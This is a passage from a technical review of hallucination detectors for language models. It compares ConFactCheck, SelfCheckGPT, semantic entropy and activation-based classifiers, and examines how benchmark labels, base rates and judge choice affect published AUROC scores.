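| Worked examples | 33.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Reason before answering | 40.3 | 8.1 | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Reason several times and take a majority vote | 42.7 | 7.1 | 65.4 | 11.8 |

The direct instruction helped in every column, but most of the drop remained. Worked examples made little difference, so the five in ConFactCheck's prompt may not help much either. Asking for reasoning improved results with plausible references and worsened them with random ones. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had explicitly overruled the reference. Changing to a newer judge such as GPT-5 worked much better than any of the prompts.

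Partial matches need a different solution. Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm, which has the judge fill in a form instead of giving one verdict. The judge first records whether the answer commits to anything, which separates refusals from wrong answers. It then chooses one of five relations to the reference: equivalent, more specific, coarser, partial or different. A program turns these choices into a score. An equivalent or more specific answer gets full credit. If no other evidence settles the matter, a coarser answer gets 0.85 and a partial one 0.6. Close relations get similar scores, so the score changes little if the judge switches between "coarser" and "equivalent".

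FactForm's average error on right and wrong answers was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the yes-or-no judge. Part of the improvement comes from a short note of facts from Wikipedia that FactForm also reads. A version with the same information but no form had an error of 0.092, so the form itself seems to help too. FactForm cost about four times as much per answer as an ordinary judge ($0.0034 against $0.0008). The yes-or-no judge was more accurate when the reference list already contained the right answer.

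FactForm's rule of giving full credit to a more specific answer would have to change for fact checking. If the original gives "28 June 1986" and the regenerated fact is "1986", the original would get full credit although nothing has confirmed the day and month. A separate label for untested detail would solve this, and the program could then send a second question about the day and month.

The prompts that Goloburda and colleagues used offer a simpler way to handle lists and refusals. They give refusals their own label and accept a partial list if every item in it is correct. Under that rule, "2022" would match "1978, 1986 and 2022", so the true sentence about Argentina would no longer be falsely flagged for its year. The list "1978, 1986 and 2006" would still fail because 2006 is wrong.

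Using several judges also helps somewhat. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five judges from different families reduced self-preference without lowering accuracy, but didn't remove it. For short facts, running five judges is a lot of extra computation for a problem that is probably minor.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17 and found that the material they received mattered more than the choice of judge. This may also hold when a judge compares two facts. Requiring a judge to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint cut false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. A fact checker could similarly require the judge to name the detail that differs before it rejects a pair. Showing the judge the question made no difference in these tests, but the judges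 were looking for errors in longer texts. When the judge sees only a short pair such as "World Cup" and "FIFA World Cup", the question may be the only clue to which sport the sentence is about, and none of these studies tested that case.

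## What the published detection scores show

Researchers test a detector by having a model answer questions with known answers, labelling each response right or wrong, and measuring how well the detector's scores separate the two groups. The result also depends on how often the model was wrong, how accurate the labels are and what they cover.

### Scores against guessing

Random guessing gives an AUC-PR equal to the share of answers that are wrong. Gupta and colleagues report this share only for Microsoft's three Phi-3 models.

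| Questions | Model size | Share wrong (guessing) | ConFactCheck | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 4B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| NQ-Open | 7B | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| NQ-Open | 13B | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| HotpotQA | 4B | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| HotpotQA | 7B | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| HotpotQA | 13B | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| WebQA | 4B | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| WebQA | 7B | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
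| WebQA | 13B | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

ConFactCheck's raw scores are highest on HotpotQA and lowest on WebQA, but its average margin over guessing is smallest on HotpotQA (0.10) and largest on WebQA (0.15). The margins also depend on the guessing score, because a higher one leaves less room for improvement. Dividing each margin by the gap between the guessing score and a perfect score gives averages of 0.28 on NQ-Open, 0.28 on HotpotQA and 0.29 on WebQA, so the method performed about equally well on all three.

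Gupta and colleagues conclude from the raw scores that detection is similar across model sizes. The margins over guessing support this only on WebQA. With the smallest model, ConFactCheck barely beat guessing on the other two datasets.

A score of 0.83 on HotpotQA is hard to judge without the corresponding shares for Llama and Qwen, but users can still compare detectors tested on the same answers. On WikiBio, guessing scores 0.73 if every sentence with an error counts as a hallucination. ConFactCheck scores 0.13 and 0.12 above that, and SelfCheck-Prompt scores 0.19 and 0.17 above it.

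The error rate matters even more to someone who has to read the flagged answers. Suppose a detector flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, whichever model wrote them. Its AUROC is 0.70 at every error rate, but its precision rises as wrong answers become more common.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 65% | 85% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 20% | 43% |
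| 5% | 14% |

The top row matches the smallest Phi-3 model on NQ-Open. The bottom row is close to Gemini 4 Carbon, which gets about 5% of the hard AA-Omniscience questions wrong. A detector that seems precise on an old, weak model could raise six false alarms for every real error when used on a current one.

### Who labelled the answers

For the three question sets, GPT-4.1 mini labelled each answer by comparing it with the dataset's reference answer. ConFactCheck uses the same model to judge whether facts match, so the same error can affect both the labels and ConFactCheck's verdicts. If GPT-4.1 mini fails to recognise an abbreviation, it may label a true answer as a hallucination and then flag the regenerated fact as a mismatch, which the test would count as a correct detection. SelfCheck-Prompt benefits less from such shared errors because Llama and Qwen judged its samples.

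The effect is probably small. Matching by word overlap, which doesn't use GPT-4.1 mini, scored about the same as the judge did without the probability test.

Gupta and colleagues also had two people label 150 answers from each set.

| Question set | GPT and annotator 1 | GPT and annotator 2 | The two annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 84% | 82.6% | 96% |
| HotpotQA | 93% | 91% | 91% |
| WebQA | 89% | 84% | 88% |

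On HotpotQA, GPT's labels matched the annotators' as often as the annotators' matched each other, which is as good as anyone could expect. On NQ-Open, the annotators almost always agreed with each other, but GPT's labels differed from theirs on about one answer in six, and most of those GPT labels are probably wrong. The appendix lists GPT-4o as the labeller, but the main text lists GPT-4.1 mini. If that isn't a slip, the annotators checked a different model from the one used to label the data for the published scores.

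Random labelling errors move every detector's AUROC towards 0.5, the score for random guessing. If right and wrong answers are equally common and 16% of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector gets an AUROC of 0.84, and one that would get 0.80 with correct labels gets 0.70. These errors don't favour any method, but they make small differences harder to see, such as many of those between ConFactCheck and SelfCheck-Prompt.

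### When a correct flag counts as a false alarm

A detector that checks single facts can lose points even on a perfectly labelled answer. In the Eisenhower building example, ConFactCheck correctly flagged the construction date, but this counted as a false alarm because the label covered only the building's name.

Such cases can also reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose two one-sentence answers each contain five key facts. The first gets only the main point wrong, so an accurate checker gives it a score of 1/5. The second gets the main point right but two minor details wrong, so it scores 2/5. The checker has found every error, but the benchmark counts the pair as misranked because only the first answer is labeled "hallucinated".

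This happens more often when answers are long, because a model that adds background to a short answer has more chances to get something wrong. Published scores on question sets may therefore understate how well ConFactCheck finds false statements. We don't know by how much, because nobody labelled the extra facts.

### Word-overlap labels and answer length

Some researchers label answers with ROUGE, a family of measures that count the words an answer shares with a reference. For example, an answer might count as right if its word-overlap F1 is at least 0.3. These labels can mark a correct answer as wrong or a wrong answer as correct.

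| Reference | Answer | F1 | Label | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mertzon | The capital of Irion County is Mertzon | 0.25 | Wrong | Right |
| December 15, 2022 | December 15, 2021 | 0.67 | Right | Wrong |

The full sentence in the first row fails only because it is longer than the reference. With labels like these, any method whose score rises with length would appear to detect hallucinations, even one that only counted words.

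Length can be a strong signal even with better labels. *From Tokens to Semantics*, which used language models to label answers, compared groups of features on SQuAD, whose questions have short answers taken from a passage. The group that included length and changes in confidence separated right from wrong answers best in 22 of 23 settings, and length was its strongest feature. The researchers warn that this may reflect the task's format, since a long reply to a question with a two-word answer is unusual. A detector should at least beat a word count, but Gupta and colleagues didn't include that baseline.

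### OpenHalDet

Detectors are hard to compare across papers because researchers test them with different models, questions and settings. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 detectors on the same answers for 17 datasets, which include trivia, summaries, mathematics and code. It used four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and ran some tests on a 70-billion-parameter model. Detectors that need samples used the same five per question, drawn at temperature 1, and GPT-4o mini labelled the answers. The benchmark doesn't include ConFactCheck or the version of SelfCheckGPT that uses an LLM judge.

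The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B. SAPLMA, MIND and PRISM are small classifiers trained on the model's internal activations. In self-evaluation, the model grades its own answer.

| Detector | All datasets | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Average token probability | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
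| Self-evaluation | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| SAPLMA | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| MIND | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| PRISM | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

On TriviaQA, SelfCheckGPT with five samples did as well as the best internal classifier. On TruthfulQA, where most errors are persistent misconceptions, it did much worse than all three classifiers. This is expected if sampling finds errors that vary between samples and misses errors that repeat. The TruthfulQA results are less certain, because with the smaller Llama 3.2 3B the test set had only 154 answers and the 95% confidence intervals for SelfCheckGPT (0.57 to 0.76) and MIND (0.67 to 0.82) overlapped.

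Across all datasets, an internal classifier scored highest on each of the four main models, beating the best sampling method by 0.06 to 0.11. Access to activations wasn't enough by itself, since several other methods that use them scored lower than averaging the token probabilities.

The best classifiers are also fast once trained. On Llama 3.2 3B, checking up to 100 answers took 4.6 seconds with SAPLMA and 441 seconds with SelfCheckGPT, including the time to generate samples. But SAPLMA needs labelled examples from the same dataset. The timing test used at most 100 answers from each of four datasets for training and testing together, and the average AUROC was 0.58 for SAPLMA and 0.77 for SelfCheckGPT. In the main test, which used the same four datasets but had more training data, SAPLMA scored 0.72 and SelfCheckGPT 0.69. The figures from the timing test are noisy because the test sets were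 small, but a company with no labelled data probably won't get the results in the table above.

Li and colleagues also used the test data to decide which end of each detector's scale meant "hallucinated". A detector with an AUROC of 0.40 is therefore reported as 0.60. None of the published scores is below 0.5, although several detectors were close to guessing. This hardly affects the strong methods, but scores in the 0.50s may mean nothing, since a user wouldn't know which end of the detector's scale meant "hallucinated".

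### HalluScan

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six methods on 600 answers. Four small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, each answered 50 questions from each of TruthfulQA, Natural Questions and ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test.

| Method | AUROC on all 600 answers |
|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | 0.688 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.638 |
| Entailment classifier | 0.584 |
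| Semantic entropy | 0.527 |
| LLM judge | 0.510 |
| Retrieval and entailment | 0.454 |

Semantic entropy, the judge and retrieval appeared to rank answers backwards, so Cherif reversed their scores before calculating these figures. Reversing a ranking turns an AUROC of *x* into 1 − *x*, so without the reversal the three methods would have scored 0.473, 0.490 and 0.546. The reversal lowered retrieval's AUROC from 0.546 to 0.454, and all three methods are close to random guessing (0.5) with or without it.

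Pooling the three datasets causes a bigger problem. The models got 93% of the TruthfulQA answers wrong, 74% of those from Natural Questions and only 2.5% of those from ARC-Challenge. Ranking items only by which dataset they came from would give an AUROC of about 0.91, far higher than any method in the table. The pooled scores therefore depend partly on how well a method separates easy question sets from hard ones.

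Self-evaluation scored higher than agreement among samples on the pooled data, but on Natural Questions, the dataset closest to checking ordinary facts, agreement scored 0.64 and self-evaluation 0.56. The judge's poor result is weak evidence against LLM judges in general. It ran on the same free graphics card as the small models under test, so it was probably much weaker than the judges in most other studies.

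Semantic entropy's scores varied widely with the set-up. Its average AUROC was 0.79 in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues, 0.60 in OpenHalDet with Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.53 in HalluScan after the reversal. The studies used different models and questions, and the two later ones drew five samples per question instead of ten.

### Tests on GPT-5.4

*From Tokens to Semantics* tested the models closest to current commercial ones. It compared 13 detectors on seven datasets with GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B. All the detectors used only sampled text and token probabilities, so the results don't show how classifiers that use a model's internal states would rank.

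A trained classifier called Stacked, which combines differences in meaning between samples with token probabilities, led or tied in 11 of 26 comparisons and was within 0.05 AUROC of the best method in 20. CoCoA, which multiplies the uncertainty of one answer by its average difference from the other samples, led or tied in seven. Methods based only on differences in meaning led in one comparison. On every dataset, the leading method's confidence interval overlapped that of at least one rival, so the exact order is uncertain.

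With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62, close to guessing on several datasets. The scores were low mainly because the samples often fell into a single group, which makes the entropy zero. This happened for 39% of questions with hallucinated answers on the least affected dataset and 99% on the most affected, a set of synthetic financial texts with similar names and figures.

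These percentages probably overstate how many errors repeat. The researchers grouped answers by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two answers that differ only in a year or digit can have very similar embeddings, so they can end up in the same group. A version that measured degrees of similarity without forming groups scored 0.75 on the financial texts, compared with 0.49 for the standard version, so the samples must have contained useful differences that the grouping hid. An LLM judge or a direct comparison of the figures might have found them.

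When the samples formed one group, token probabilities helped detect hallucinations, but not reliably. Depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the hallucinated answers in these cases looked more certain than the typical correct answer. GPT-5.4 returned the probability of only one candidate per token, so ConFactCheck's test of the top five can't be run with it.

### Larger models

Li and colleagues' results give some idea of how related methods perform on a model much larger than those in ConFactCheck's main tests. The table shows AUROC on TriviaQA.

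| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| SAPLMA | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| MIND | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

SelfCheckGPT's detection score fell by 0.20 between the 8B and 70B models, while the scores of the two classifiers fell by 0.05 or less. This fits the finding by Tan and colleagues that a greater share of larger models' errors repeat in every sample. But the drop appears in only one model, which is from a slightly different release, and SelfCheckGPT's score had risen between 3B and 8B. The results therefore don't show a steady trend that could be extended to the leading models of 2026.

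Those models probably make fewer errors on ordinary questions, which lowers a detector's precision. Errors that a model would correct if asked again have probably also become rarer. The trivia sets that dominate these tests are probably now too easy to produce many errors, so developers will have to test detectors on harder material.

### Other languages

Gupta and colleagues tested ConFactCheck only in English. For many languages, the tagging software it needs is poor or doesn't exist.

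In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested other detectors on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. On questions about capitals, the models' accuracy was 64% lower in Bengali than in English and 66% lower in Urdu. The AUROC of a classifier trained on internal activations was only 6% lower in Bengali and 11% lower in Urdu.

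The comparison makes the detector look somewhat more robust than it is, because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, not 0. An 11% fall takes the score from 0.79 in English to about 0.70 in Urdu, which removes nearly a third of the detector's advantage over guessing. This loss is still much smaller than the fall in accuracy.

This classifier had training examples in each language. When Datta and colleagues trained a similar one only on English, its AUROC on capitals fell from 0.80 in English to about 0.52 in Urdu, hardly better than guessing. Internal classifiers outperformed SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy in all five languages, but the study used the simple version of SelfCheckGPT that counts words, and a stronger version might have narrowed the gap.

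### Specialist fields

There is less evidence from specialist fields. On 200 finance and law questions, GPT-5.4's semantic entropy scored 0.51, compared with 0.62 on HotpotQA. The best method in *From Tokens to Semantics* scored 0.72 on both. The finance questions often depend on an exact date or amount, and a wrong answer may differ from the right one by a single digit. None of the three benchmark comparisons includes a medical dataset. HalluScan has a "scientific" category, but it consists of TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions, so it is a poor guide to how well detectors would work on scientific papers.

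### An experiment that would settle the dispute

A decisive test would start with long and short answers from several current models, in specialist fields as well as general knowledge. Two people would independently split each answer into facts, check every fact against sources, and label it true, false or unverified. No detector's judge would help with the labelling. FactSelfCheck's labelled facts come close to this design, but GPT-4o labelled them, and GPT-3 wrote the biographies they came from.

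The test would need to be large, because current models make few errors. If 5% of facts are false, a test needs 10,000 facts to include 500 false ones. With 500 false facts and an AUROC near 0.8, the 95% margin of error is about 0.02. With 50 false facts, the margin is about 0.08, which is larger than most of the differences between the methods here.

The researchers would then sort the false facts by how they behave, using different samples from the ones the detectors see. Otherwise the result would partly follow from the definition, as it did for semantic entropy in the test by Tan and colleagues. Three groups would be useful:

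- errors that change when the model gets the same prompt again
- errors that survive repetition but change when the model gets a short question about the fact
- errors that survive both

Each method would use the same judge and get the same compute per answer, including any hidden reasoning and the judge's work. ConFactCheck might use its compute on one question per fact, SelfCheckGPT on a few full samples, and an outside check on searches. The researchers would also include simple baselines, such as answer length and asking the original question again at temperature 0. For models that don't allow a low temperature or reveal token probabilities, they would test ConFactCheck without the steps that need them and run the full version on an open model.

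The main result would be a separate AUROC for each group of errors, and the precision among the few facts an editor has time to read. If asking one short question per fact detected errors that change between samples as well as sampling does, using the same compute, there would be little reason to draw more samples for that purpose. A clear lead for ConFactCheck in the middle group would show that isolating a fact helps detect errors that repetition misses. In the last group, every method that relies only on the model's own answers should do little better than guessing, and the test would measure how many of those errors an outside source catches.
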